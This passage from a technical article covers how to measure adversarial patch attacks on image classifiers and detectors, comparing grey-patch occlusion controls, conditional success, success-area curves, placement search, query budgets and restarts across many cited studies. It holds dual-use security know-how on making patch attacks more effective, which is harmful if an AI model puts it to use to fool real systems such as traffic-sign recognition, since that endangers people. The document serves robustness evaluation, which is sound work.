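Another reason to separate the two effects is that they can rank models in opposite orders, as they did in the same experiment. With 96 corrupted squares, ResNet-50 failed on 18.2% of images and DeiT-small on 7.4%. With one adversarial square, ResNet-50 failed on 30.6% and DeiT-small on 61.5%. A success rate that mixes errors from lost information with errors from the pattern could favour either model, depending on patch size.

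The assumption that grey only hides pixels is weaker, because of missingness bias. Any pasted patch also adds edges to the picture. *Patch Shortcuts* (2021) attributes a few errors to such edges and other artefacts, though it found their effect minor compared with that of the patch content. A grey control has the same outline as the adversarial patch, so it accounts for much of the edge effect, but not for the effect of the grey itself. Testers can check for this last effect with a second control, such as the randomly generated patches that Pintor and colleagues used.

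If the classifier gets an image right with the grey patch and wrong with the pattern, that doesn't prove the pattern caused the error. The classifier gets some images only narrowly right with the grey patch, and another harmless patch might make it get them wrong. Suppose the tester swaps the grey patch for a plain beige one. Of the 700 images the classifier got right with grey, it now gets 50 wrong, but it gets 50 of the other images right. Beige and grey cause the same number of errors, so the attack gain over grey is zero. Conditional success is 50 / 700, or 7%, even though there was no attack. The true floor for conditional success is therefore somewhat above zero, and a tester can estimate it by putting a second neutral patch through the same formula.

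Most of this reasoning also applies to classification, with "the label is correct" in place of "the box is in the right place", but the results do not. Liang and colleagues' conditional success rates, which ranged from 9.2% to 78.3% on 331 test images, measure how often models fail to locate a person. They also found that the control mattered most for models that draw tight boxes, because covering the centre of a person makes a tight box lose overlap. A classifier draws no boxes, so how much a grey patch harms it must depend on other things, such as whether the patch hides the digits on a sign.

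### Why not simply subtract?

Liang and colleagues argue that subtracting the grey-patch errors can understate the effect of the pattern when the grey patch already causes many failures. Suppose a classifier fails on 900 of 1,000 images with the grey patch and on all 1,000 with the adversarial patch. The attack gain over grey is only 10 percentage points, but conditional success is 100%, because the adversarial patch caused failures on all 100 images that the classifier still got right with the grey patch.

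Subtraction treats every image that grey breaks as one that the pattern did not. But the pattern might have broken many of those images even if covering had done no harm, and the test cannot show which. Conditional success leaves them out. If no image recovers between one run and the next, the two measures are linked by

attack gain over grey = (accuracy under grey) * (conditional success)

In the first example this is 70% * 50%, or 35 points.

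Medical statisticians face the same choice when they describe a treatment that raises a risk. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, revisit a proposal that the biostatistician Mindel Sheps made in 1958: for a harmful treatment, compare the proportions of people who escape the harm. Let m0 be the error rate with the grey patch and m1 the error rate with the adversarial patch. Their version of the measure is

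1 - (1 - m1) / (1 - m0) = 1 - 0.35 / 0.70 = 50%

This gives the conditional success rate from the two totals alone, again provided that no image recovers. The rate is also better for predicting results under new conditions. Suppose that in fog the grey patch alone causes errors on 80% of images. Adding the 35 points from the first test predicts an impossible error rate of 115%. Applying the 50% conditional rate to the other 20% of images predicts a total error rate of 90%.

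For that prediction to hold, Huitfeldt and colleagues require that the treatment never prevents the harm in someone who would otherwise have suffered it, and that susceptibility to the treatment is independent of the background risk. For patches, the second condition means that the pattern would have broken the images that grey breaks as often as it breaks the rest. This is doubtful, since both kinds of patch probably succeed most often where the classifier's lead was already narrow. If so, the images that survive the grey patch are harder to break, and 50% understates the pattern's success rate on the whole set.

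The 35-point difference is still worth reporting because it measures a practical gain that conditional success does not. An attacker who prints a pattern instead of using a blank sticker causes 35 more errors per 100 images.

### Every model gets its own test set

The main objection to conditional success is that each model has its own test set, so a weak model may look robust because its set is easy. The same objection applies to counting only the images a model classifies correctly before the attack.

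Liang and colleagues tested eleven models on 999 street scenes and acknowledge that each model's conditional success rate is calculated on its own set of scenes. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the second-lowest rate, at 9.6%. But it found the person in only 366 scenes with the grey patch, and still found the person with the adversarial patch in about 331 of those, a third of all the scenes tested. PaliGemma 2-3B looks worse at 15.4%, but with nothing covered it found the person in 86.7% of scenes, compared with 51.1% for MiniCPM-V 4.6.

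The sets can also contain images that a model gets wrong when nothing is covered. InternVL3-2B found the person in 27.6% of the uncovered scenes, or about 276, but in 305 scenes with the grey patch. So at least 29 of those 305 were scenes it had failed on without the patch. A tester can exclude such cases by keeping only images the model gets right both uncovered and with the grey patch.

*InfraPatch* reports targeted attacks on four classifiers related to CLIP, using 300 infrared-style images. An image was eligible if the classifier labelled it correctly before the attack and that label was not the attacker's target class, "giraffe". The last column divides the same successes by all 300 images to show the effect of counting only clean-correct images.

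| Classifier | Eligible images | Successes | Success, eligible images | Success, all 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 165 | 157 | 95.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 132 | 132 | 100% | 44.0% |
| MetaCLIP | 173 | 158 | 91.3% | 52.7% |
| EVA-CLIP | 180 | 167 | 92.8% | 55.7% |

The attack's success rate against OpenCLIP is the highest among eligible images and the lowest among all 300, because OpenCLIP classified the fewest images correctly before the attack. Neither column shows which classifier would best resist the attack on the same images.

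One remedy is to use only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a test set of 100 images that all five models got right. Gu and colleagues did the same for each pair of models they compared. For conditional success, the common set would contain the images that every model gets right under the grey patch.

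Using a common set of images makes the comparison fair, but the set shrinks as models are added and is biased towards easy images, and adding one weak model can change every model's score. This method suits a single study better than a figure that a manufacturer publishes once and others compare with years later. For that purpose, a tester could publish the result for each image in all three runs, so that anyone could calculate every measure in the first table on whatever set they chose.

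### Hitting the attacker's class

Targeted success is less vulnerable to the occlusion problem. A blank cover removes evidence for the right class, but the errors it causes tend to scatter over many classes and usually don't favour the one the attacker chose in advance. *PatchAttack* (2020) is consistent with this. It achieved a strong untargeted attack using single-coloured patches, with a program choosing how to place them, but its strong targeted results came after the program could also use textures.

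The controls in *InfraPatch* test the point directly. The full attack chose a location and optimised the grey levels of a patch covering about 5% of each image. The researchers compared it with three simpler versions:

| Patch content | Position | Targeted success on CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Chosen by search | 95.2% |
| Optimised | Random | 88.5% |
| Grey levels not optimised | Random | 0% |
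| Grey levels not optimised | Centre | 0% |

Covering 5% of the image was never enough to make the classifier predict "giraffe", so the attack needed the optimised content. Searching for a position added less than 7 points, and part of that gain may come from extra computation, since the full attack could use up to 340 optimisation steps and the random-position version only 300.

The zeros mean only that the chosen target never appeared, as *InfraPatch* notes, so the unoptimised patches may still have caused other errors. With 30 categories of image plus the giraffe, each image had at least 30 possible wrong answers. If a grey patch had caused 20 errors among CLIP's 165 eligible images, spread evenly across the wrong answers, fewer than one would have been "giraffe". Measuring the damage from covering would require an untargeted count for the same patches.

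Occlusion alone can sometimes produce a targeted success too. If hiding the digits makes the 30, 50 and 80 signs look alike, a blank sticker on a 30 sign may well produce "50", and an attacker whose target was "50" would get the credit. The same could happen with "crossword puzzle", one of the classes that classifiers tend to predict when squares of an image are blacked out. When classes are few or similar, testers should therefore also count how often the neutral patch produces the attacker's target class. The photograph of a real toaster that Brown and colleagues used is a harder comparison than a neutral patch, because it contained real evidence for the target class.

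Targeted success counts only the error the attacker wanted, so it can also make a model look much safer than it is, as it did for ResNet-50 in Kumar and Agarwal's tests. If a car fails to recognise a stop sign, it may matter little which wrong sign it reports.

The gap between targeted and untargeted success depends on the attack, so one rate cannot substitute for the other. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), a patch generator trained only for visual realism had an overall success rate of 38.5% and reached the target class 12.2% of the time. When training also included the attack objective and another patch loss, both rates were 97.9%.

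## Attack success as a function of patched area

An attack success rate applies only to the patch size tested, even when the tester has fixed the goal and the eligible images. Repeating the attack at several sizes gives the success-area curve, S(a), where a is the patched area and S is the attack success rate. This curve resembles the accuracy-occlusion curve, but it depends on the attack program as well as the classifier. A grey square of a given size is the same in every laboratory, whereas an attack program has to search for a new pattern at each size. Each point is the success rate of the best patch that one program found, so a better program could raise it.

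### Reading the curve

S(0.05) is the success rate of patches that cover 5% of the image. Two classifiers that both fail completely at that size may differ a lot at 1%, so testers can instead choose a success rate q and report the smallest area that reaches it:

a_q = the smallest a for which S(a) >= q

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) reports an early measurement on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The attack tried every position in each image. Patches of 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 pixels succeeded on 19%, 45% and 80% of the images. An attacker therefore needed to cover about 5% of the image to succeed nearly half the time, and 3% for similar pictures of clothing.

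The average height of the curve up to a stated limit L is the area under it divided by L. Patch sizes are rarely evenly spaced, so each strip needs its own width:

AUC(L) = (1/L) * [sum from i = 0 to n - 1 of (a_(i+1) - a_i) * (S_i + S_(i+1)) / 2]

Here a_0 is 0 and a_n is L. A high value means that the classifier is easy to attack.

### From pixels to per cent

Many papers give only the side length of a square patch in pixels. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the patch covers a fraction (side / 224)^2 of the image, so doubling the side quadruples the patched area.

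| Side of patch | Pixels in patch | Patched area |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 256 | 0.5% |
| 25 | 625 | 1.25% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 5.0% |
| 64 | 4,096 | 8.2% |
| 96 | 9,216 | 18.4% |
| 112 | 12,544 | 25.0% |

Some published conversions from pixels to percentage of image area are wrong. Kimhi and colleagues convert 25 and 50 pixels correctly but describe a 10-pixel patch as covering "barely 2 %" of the image, ten times the true figure. At the positions their placement program chose, that patch fooled ResNet-18 on 27% of images, and a 25-pixel patch fooled it on 29%. Plotting these results against the printed percentages would make the smaller patch appear to cover more of the image than the larger one.

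Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, give the area of a 96-pixel patch as 16% of the image, and elsewhere as about a quarter and close to a fifth. The correct figure is 18.4%. The error matters because two of the defences they tested could no longer prove anything useful at that patch size. Stating the patch's side length, the image size and the percentage together would let readers catch such errors.

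### Measured curves

The patch generator in *Seeing Isn't Believing* produced this curve for a ResNet classifier on ImageNet photographs:

| Side of patch | Patched area | Any wrong class | Attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.13% | 19.3% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 0.5% | 80.2% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 2.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| 64 | 8.2% | 99.99% | 99.98% |
| 128 | 32.7% | 100% | 100% |

Almost all of the rise in attack success occurs below 2% of the image area, so the AUC depends heavily on the area limit L. If success at zero area is 0, the AUC for any wrong class is 77% with L = 2% and 98% with L = 33%.

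It is not entirely clear where the patch was placed in this test or which images were counted. The figures for 32 and 64 pixels match, or nearly match, the study's results for ResNet-50 with the patch on the region that most influenced a second network, which suggests the same placement here. At a random position, the 32-pixel patch succeeded only 5% of the time. The printed formula counts every wrong prediction, and ResNet-50 was wrong on about 25% of the images without a patch. By that formula, even a harmless patch should score about 25%, yet the 8-pixel patch scored 19.3%. The researchers may have counted only images that the model classified correctly without a patch.

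Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, attacked a large Swin transformer with full knowledge of the model, using patches designed to be hard for people to notice. They used 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly and counted an attack as successful only when the prediction became "toaster". The success rate was 72.2% with 2% of the image patched, 90.7% with 4%, 94.2% with 6%, 97.3% with 8% and 99.4% with 14%.

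Those attacks used up to 1,000 optimisation steps per patch. When Dutta and Zhang fixed the area at 6% and varied the number of steps, success rose from 86.0% at 500 steps to 97.3% at 2,000 and 98.6% at 3,500. Doubling the steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised success as much as enlarging the patch from 6% to 8%. A success-area curve is hard to interpret unless the tester states the number of steps and keeps it the same at every patch size.

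Measurements on the steep part of the curve also need the most repetition. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an attack on OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The curve has a similar shape, although the task is not classification. Success was modest up to 1% of the image, then 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% above that. The researchers repeated each attack from three random starting points, and the results varied most at areas of 2 to 3%.

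### A defence that held up to 20%

An older set of curves shows how the summaries can disagree. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, introduced the rectangular occlusion attack, in which the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with an adversarial pattern. The attack first slides a grey rectangle over the image to find the position that increases the classifier's error most, then optimises the pixels inside. A faster version tries only 30 positions, shortlisted using the model's gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the error.

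Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on images attacked in this way, with rectangles covering about 10% of the image. They then tested the classifiers with universal patches of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. The table gives robust accuracy for a classifier that recognises ten people's faces. The last column is the average height of each curve up to 25%.

| Training | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
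|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 19.4% | 9.8% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| 100 by 50, full search | 99.3% | 98.7% | 97.8% | 97.2% | 81.2% | 24.2% | 87.3% |
| 100 by 50, gradient search | 99.5% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.4% | 57.5% | 24.6% | 80.4% |
| 70 by 70, full search | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 63.2% | 44.1% | 85.4% |
| 70 by 70, gradient search | 98.8% | 97.5% | 96.3% | 93.8% | 92.2% | 31.3% | 89.0% |

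Patches became very effective against the ordinary classifier once they covered about 10% of the image. The defence kept working well beyond the patch size used in training, then failed abruptly between 20% and 25%, so a test that stopped at 20% would have missed the failure. The two classifiers trained with 70 by 70 squares have averages within 4 points of each other, but one is 29 points better at 20% and the other is 13 points better at 25%.

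On traffic signs, the decline was more gradual. The ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 58.6% when the patch covered 10% of the image, and to 22.5% at 25%. The best version of the defence started lower, at 94.7%, and fell to 72.3% at 20% and 58.7% at 25%.

These results apply to the attack that Wu and colleagues ran, which optimised one patch for many images and placed it at random. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives an a_q of about 9% of the image for a 50% error rate on the ordinary face classifier, compared with about 0.3% for the ResNet in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. The face classifier had ten classes instead of 1,000 and faced a less powerful attack, so this difference does not mean that it is 30 times as robust.

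### When more area must help

A larger patch seems bound to be at least as harmful as a smaller one. For an attacker who knows the image and may choose any pixel values, this is provable. Zhou and colleagues model such an attacker with the patch equation, letting the patch content come from any image at all. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that some 32-pixel patch makes the classifier get image x wrong.
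2. Choose a 64-pixel region that contains this patch.
3. Fill the spare part of the region with the pixels that x already has there.
4. The altered image is exactly the same as before, so the classifier makes the same error.

If each larger patch region contains the smaller one, the share of images for which a successful patch exists therefore cannot fall as the patch grows. This also holds for targeted attacks. Area alone is not enough, because a strip of 1 by 224 pixels covers 0.4% of the image but does not fit inside a 50-pixel square, which covers 5%. An image could be vulnerable to the strip and still withstand every such square.

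A larger universal patch is not guaranteed to succeed at least as often as a smaller one, because its extra area cannot match the original pixels of every image. Enlarging a fixed pattern also changes its details and which parts of the scene it covers.

Even an attack on known images can produce a falling curve if the patch generator searches badly. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, enlarging central patches from 32 to 64 pixels reduced success against DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, from 91.5% to 79.7%. Success also fell for two of the four transformers. The smaller central square lies inside the larger one, so there must be 64-pixel patches that succeed on at least 91.5% of the images. The generator therefore fell at least 11.8 points short of the best possible result, and the drop is not evidence that DenseNet-121 withstands larger patches better.

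Testers can correct for dips in the success curve when they model an attacker who knows the image. Once an image has failed against one patch, they can count it as a failure for every larger region that contains that patch. They should leave dips in the curve for a universal patch, since those may be real.

Researchers who plot attack success against patched area should say whether they optimised a new patch at each size. Kimhi and colleagues shrank ready-made 50-pixel patches to 25 and 10 pixels, so their curve partly measures how well a pattern works after shrinking. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that patches optimised at large scales were more likely to work at small scales than the reverse.

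### One square, a thin strip or four patches

Patches that cover the same percentage of an image can have very different shapes. *PatchCleanser* (2021) considers an attacker who may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, which allows thousands of shapes, from strips 1 pixel wide to squares of 22 by 22.

The difference matters for a model such as ViT-B/16, which divides an image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. A 22-pixel square touches between 4 and 9 tiles. A strip of 2 by 224 pixels has slightly fewer pixels but touches at least 14 tiles and fills only a small part of each. Whether an attacker gains more by controlling a few tiles almost completely or many tiles slightly may depend on the model.

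Area seems to be a reasonable measure for compact shapes. In Dutta and Zhang's tests, a circle covering 11% of the image succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a square covering 10% and 99.0% for one covering 12%. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) compares four-pixel shapes on MNIST, using a network trained to resist squares. The share of images with a provably correct prediction was 91.6% for squares and diamonds, 92.3% for parallelograms and 92.5% for lines. However, patches this small can't differ much in shape.

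Shape can matter much more when the attacker optimises it. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) describes patches that hide pedestrians from a detector using visible-light and infrared cameras. With position and size fixed, optimised outlines succeeded 73.3% of the time, circles 15.0% and squares 2.5%. These results are for detection rather than classification, but they show that a threat model should state which shapes the attacker may use.

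An attacker may also divide the area among several patches. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) attacked ResNet-50 with one, two and four patches in mirrored positions. Patches optimised for each image succeeded on 89.6%, 94.3% and 98.5% of images. Copies of a universal patch succeeded on 21.5%, 33.5% and 29.2%, so four copies succeeded less often than two.

It is unclear whether the number of patches or their total area caused the rise in the first set of figures. Byrd Victorica and colleagues write in one place that they added new regions to a first patch of 32 by 32 pixels, which would raise the total from 2.0% to 8.2% of the image, but elsewhere that the attacked region stayed fixed. In their tests on detecting people, they kept the total area constant, using either one patch covering 20% of the box around a person or two covering 10% each. Success fell from 80.9% with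 one patch to 51.4% with two, but they had made the two patches by shrinking and moving a single-patch design without optimising it again.

### Semi-transparent patches

Patched area assumes that the patch replaces the pixels beneath it. A semi-transparent patch only mixes with them, so the patch equation needs an opacity t between 0 and 1:

x' = (1 - t * M) * x + t * M * p

A patch with opacity t = 0.1 could cover the entire image without changing any pixel by more than about 26 of the 255 brightness levels. Its patched area would be 100%, but the attack would have more in common with the faint changes of classic adversarial examples than with an opaque patch. Reports on translucent patches therefore need to give the opacity as well as the area.

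For a fixed patch area, limiting how much each pixel can change can have a large effect on attack success. Dutta and Zhang compared several attacks that each covered 14% of the image. Against the large Swin transformer, an attack with no limit on pixel values succeeded every time, while one that could change each pixel by at most 16 levels succeeded 70.5% of the time. Against VGG16, an older convolutional network, the limited attack succeeded slightly more often than the unlimited one (96.5% compared with 93.6%), so success also depends on the quality of the two attack programs.

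### Resized images and small objects

Enlarging an image doesn't change the percentage that a patch covers, but it can give the attacker more pixels to control. Zhou and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-100 to 224 by 224 and considered patches 14 and 35 pixels wide. These correspond to widths of 2 and 5 pixels in the original images and cover 0.4% and 2.4% of the image at either size. But an attacker who adds the smaller patch after the enlargement chooses 196 pixels, compared with 4 if the patch is added before. *MRCert* (2026) also gives patch sizes as 16 and 32 pixels on images rescaled to 224 by 224. Papers that give patch sizes on resized images should state the original resolution and whether the patch is added before or after resizing.

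Cropping changes the percentage of the image that a patch covers. A 50 by 50 pixel patch covers 3.8% of a 256 by 256 image, but 5.0% of a 224 by 224 crop of it.

As with occlusion, a patch of a given area can hide a much larger share of a small object than of a large one, so the analysis also needs a curve of attack success against the share of the object hidden.

*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) sets the side of each patch to a fixed multiple of the diagonal of the person's bounding box. It optimises every patch as a grid of 300 by 300 pixels, whatever its final size, so a larger patch does not give the attacker more values to choose.

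### When the patch hides the object

If a patch can cover everything that identifies an object, a wrong answer no longer reveals much about the classifier. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a 96-pixel block that hid the whole object in some photographs and made classification almost impossible. In a ten-class test, they could still prove that the prediction for 50.7% of images would be correct wherever a patch of that size was placed, so the area at which a patch hides too much varies between images. With a 192-pixel patch, which covers 73% of the image, their defence did no better than chance.

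A patch that covers an entire object may still leave clues about what the object is. *REAP* (2022) tests detectors on traffic signs with simulated patches, including one large enough to cover the whole sign. That patch succeeded 78% of the time against a detector trained to resist attacks. The detector could still use the sign's outline, but it confused classes that had the same shape and differed only in size.

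The results of *Seeing Isn't Believing* on German traffic signs suggest that as a patch grows, it causes errors more by covering the sign and less through its pattern. Enlarging a centred patch, placed roughly over the sign, from 32 to 64 pixels raised ViT-B/16's error rate from 41.5% to 77.0%, but the share of images assigned to the attacker's class fell from 29.0% to 24.7%. The extra errors went to other classes, which would be expected if the larger patch mainly hid the sign. The cause remains uncertain without an occlusion control.

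Plotting the curve for a grey patch beside the success-area curve would help locate this limit. In a test with many classes, the two curves must almost meet at very large areas for untargeted attacks, because accuracy under grey is already near chance. Testers could set L at the largest area where the grey patch, in the positions open to the attacker, raises the error rate by no more than a stated amount, such as 10 percentage points. For traffic signs, that limit may be low, since the blank mask that hid the digits on speed-limit signs covered only 8 or 9% of the image.

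## What the attacker may choose besides area

A success-area curve shows how the success rate changes as the patch grows while the attacker's other options stay fixed. These options include choosing the patch's position, studying the model and its defences, running the optimisation for longer, and sending the model trial images. Changing any of them can move the success rate by tens of percentage points at the same patched area.

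### Average and worst position

PatchMap, a benchmark that Kimhi and colleagues released in 2025, measures the effect of position alone. It uses ready-made patches and one classifier, ResNet-50. A program pastes a patch at every second pixel across and down each ImageNet photograph, which gives 12,544 positions (112 by 112), and records the predicted class and confidence for each. It does this with patches 50, 25 and 10 pixels wide.

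The preprint describes testing ten patches on all 50,000 validation images. That would take almost 19 billion classifications, but the preprint reports fewer than 200 million. The journal version by Kimhi and colleagues explains most of the difference, although it repeats the old description in places. Kimhi and colleagues tried all ten patches on only 50 images, then used the two that did best, "Plate" and "Guitar", on 2,000 images for the main data. The main results therefore describe the strongest patches in the set.

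There are several ways to turn such a sweep into a success rate. Take the N images that the classifier gets right without a patch, and let v_i be the share of positions at which the patch makes it get image i wrong. Then:

average success = (sum of v_i) / N

quantile success at q = (number of images with v_i > q) / N

worst-position success = (number of images with v_i > 0) / N

Worst-position success is the quantile success at q = 0. The average is the area under the quantile curve from q = 0 to q = 1, because an image with v_i = 0.3 counts at every q below 0.3. Readers can therefore calculate both figures if the whole curve is published.

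Two patches with the same average success across positions can differ greatly at the position worst for the classifier. If one patch fools 40% of images at every position, and another fools every image at 40% of positions and none at the rest, both have an average success of 40%. At the worst position, the first fools 40% of images and the second fools all of them.

PatchMap contains a milder case of this. The figures below are for ResNet-50, and the two columns come from different sets of images.

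| Patch | Side in pixels | Random position | Some position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 | 39% | 84% |
| Guitar | 50 | 32% | 94% |
| Plate | 25 | 19% | 79% |
| Guitar | 25 | 19% | 82% |

At 50 pixels, Plate is the stronger patch if the attacker cannot choose its position, and Guitar is stronger if they can. Patch size also matters much less when the attacker can choose the position. Halving the width of Plate cuts its average success by half but its worst-position success by only 5 points. Even a 10-pixel patch, which covers 0.2% of the image, fools the classifier in at least one position on 69% of images.

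The 84% applies to an attacker who knows the exact image and can test thousands of positions on the model. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has far less control over where it appears in the camera's picture. Choosing a position without querying the model helps the attacker much less. The abstract reports that placing the patch over the main object gains 8 to 13 points over random or fixed placement, but across the six models in the journal's results table, the 50-pixel Plate patch placed this way gained on average about 5 points over random placement and 11 over fixed.

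A search over 12,544 patch positions also succeeds on images that the classifier only just got right, and a grey square might cause errors on many of those too. PatchMap has no neutral patch, so its results can't show how many. An occlusion control for a worst-position figure has to try a grey square at the same positions and count the images misclassified at one or more of them.

An evaluation should also state how many positions it tests. A 50-pixel patch fits inside the image at only 7,744 points (88 by 88) of a two-pixel grid. Kimhi and colleagues write that they discard placements outside the frame, but their total of 150.5 million classifications includes every point on the grid. If the discarded placements were still counted as failed attacks, quantile success would be zero for every q above 62%.

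### Ready-made patches

The patches in PatchMap come from ImageNet-Patch, which Pintor and colleagues built in 2022 as a repeatable test that needs little computation. Optimising a new patch for every model takes a lot of computation, and a poorly tuned optimisation makes the model look more robust than it is. Pintor and colleagues therefore optimised ten patches once, each for a different target class, on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. They pasted each patch onto 5,000 photographs with random shifts and rotations of up to 22.5 degrees. To test a classifier, a laboratory only has to run it on the resulting 50,000 images.

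The test gives clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, both had a clean accuracy of 69.7%. With the patches, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 28.9%, and it assigned 43.1% of images to the attacker's class. GoogLeNet's accuracy fell to 46.9%, and it assigned 9.0% of images to that class. This gap may be partly because Pintor and colleagues had not optimised the patches on GoogLeNet. The attacker's class was among GoogLeNet's ten highest scores on 48.2% of images, so the patches often raised the score of that class without making it the model's prediction.

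Pintor and colleagues then tested 127 models. With randomly generated patches, a model's clean accuracy predicted its robust accuracy well. With the optimised patches the relationship was looser, and models trained to resist adversarial changes kept more of their accuracy than their clean accuracy predicted. They call the test an approximate first check, which can be made more accurate by attacking the model itself.

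Later studies have reused the patches, including PatchMap and Kumar and Agarwal's tests of newer classifiers. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) released a larger set for detectors in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, with 94 patches on 94,000 images. They optimised these patches directly on 11 detectors, so a test on one of those detectors does not depend on transfer.

Passing a test with fixed patches shows resistance to those patches only. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested patches on a model that classifies infrared images. A patch succeeded 94.3% of the time before the model was retrained on images containing such patches, and 15.3% afterwards. A new patch optimised against the retrained model succeeded 78.0% of the time. A manufacturer could likewise train a classifier on the ten public patches and pass the test without making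 the classifier much safer. Reports should therefore state the patch set, the models it came from and whether the tested classifier was trained on it.

### Knowledge and queries

A query is one trial image that a black-box attacker sends to the model. *Sparse-RS* (2020) compares query attacks with transfer attacks, which make the patch on a different network, using universal 50-pixel patches against the classifier VGG. The transferred patches made VGG predict the attacker's chosen class on 1.3% or 3.3% of images, depending on the method. With 100,000 queries to VGG, four methods reached between 45.8% and 72.9%, and a fifth reached 35.1%. Testing only transfer attacks would therefore have made VGG seem far more robust than it was.

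Success rates at the same query limit can vary widely between attack methods, so the name and version of the attack program belong in the report along with the limit. In another test in *Sparse-RS*, attackers could make 10,000 queries per image to find an untargeted 20-pixel patch. The success rate on VGG was 46.1% for the weakest method and 87.8% for the strongest, while an attack with full access to the model reached 98.3%.

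Averaging query counts over successes alone can make a weak attack look efficient, because an attack that breaks only the easiest images may need few queries for each. *Sparse-RS* avoids this by including failed images in its statistics. One targeted attack succeeded on 48.6% of images, so its median query count was the full limit of 50,000.

An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it, but measured results sometimes show the opposite. When *Sparse-RS* allowed changes to a few scattered pixels instead of a patch, its query-based method made VGG misclassify 92.8% of images, compared with 89.6% for the best full-access method. This points to a weakness in the full-access methods. Testers with full access should also run a strong query-based attack and count an image as broken if either attack succeeds.

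### Steps and restarts

Attack programs improve a patch step by step, and can restart from a new random pattern and position. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) varied the number of steps and the number of restarts. They attacked classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with 8 by 8 pixel patches that stayed clear of the centre. The table gives the error rate under attack, with 3 restarts in the first three columns.

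| Training | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| With random patches | 54.7% | 93.8% | 97.5% | 99.4% |
| With adversarial patches, fixed position | 31.2% | 43.3% | 73.9% | 71.2% |
| With adversarial patches, random position | 16.4% | 18.1% | 57.2% | 33.0% |

A flat curve is weak evidence that an attack has reached its maximum effect. The last classifier's error rate rose by less than 2 points between 10 and 100 steps, then more than tripled between 100 and 1,000.

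The attacks in the two right-hand columns both use 3,000 total steps per image, but their results differ by 24 points for that classifier. Long runs worked better against it, while many short runs worked slightly better against the classifier trained with random patches. Reports should therefore give steps and restarts separately, not just the total.

The amount of computation in a step also varies. One version of the attack by Rao and colleagues tests four neighbouring positions at each step, which takes four extra runs of the classifier. To account for this, *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same limit on the number of times it may run the model or compute its gradients.

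### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

These differences share a cause. For an attacker who makes a separate patch for each image, robustness depends on the worst patch the threat model allows, and an attack program examines only some of them. Let r_i(p, l) be 1 if the classifier gets image i right with patch content p at position l, and 0 otherwise. Following the definition in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*:

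true robust accuracy = (1/N) * [sum over images i of the minimum of r_i(p, l) over all allowed p and l]

Here N is the total number of test images. The minimum over some of the allowed patches can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so the robust accuracy measured in any attack run is at least as high as the true value. The two are equal only if the attack finds a successful patch for every image that has one. The same holds for a universal patch, except that the attacker must find one p that works well across the whole set. Only a proof that covers every patch can give a lower bound on the true value.

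The bound is valid only if the attack stays within the threat model, and testers can get this wrong too. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a defence against faint changes to the whole image. In an earlier version of the report, a bug made the changes ten times larger than allowed, so that version's figures were not valid bounds. The corrected attack still cut robust accuracy from 48% to 14% on one dataset and from 62% to 11% on another.

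When valid attacks give different robust accuracies, the lowest is the tightest upper bound on the true figure. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) tests a defence for CLIP against whole-image changes, using an attack with an adjustable setting. Three values of the setting gave robust accuracies of 39.6%, 27.2% and 34.7%. The true figure is therefore at most 27.2%, and the 34% average overstates it. Counting an image as robust only if it survives all three attacks could lower the bound further.

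### Signs that an attack has failed

A high robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack broke down. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six automatic checks to help tell these apart. Several use the loss, a number that tracks how close the attack is to its goal. The checks flag a problem when:

- the program can't compute gradients, or they are all zero
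- tiny changes to the image make the loss jump about
- the program finds a successful image on the way but returns a later one that fails
- the loss is still improving when the program stops
- the attack fools a simplified copy of the system but not the system itself
- the attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change.

The last check also applies to patches. With no limit on area, the attacker could replace the entire picture with a photograph of something else, so an attack that still fails must be flawed.

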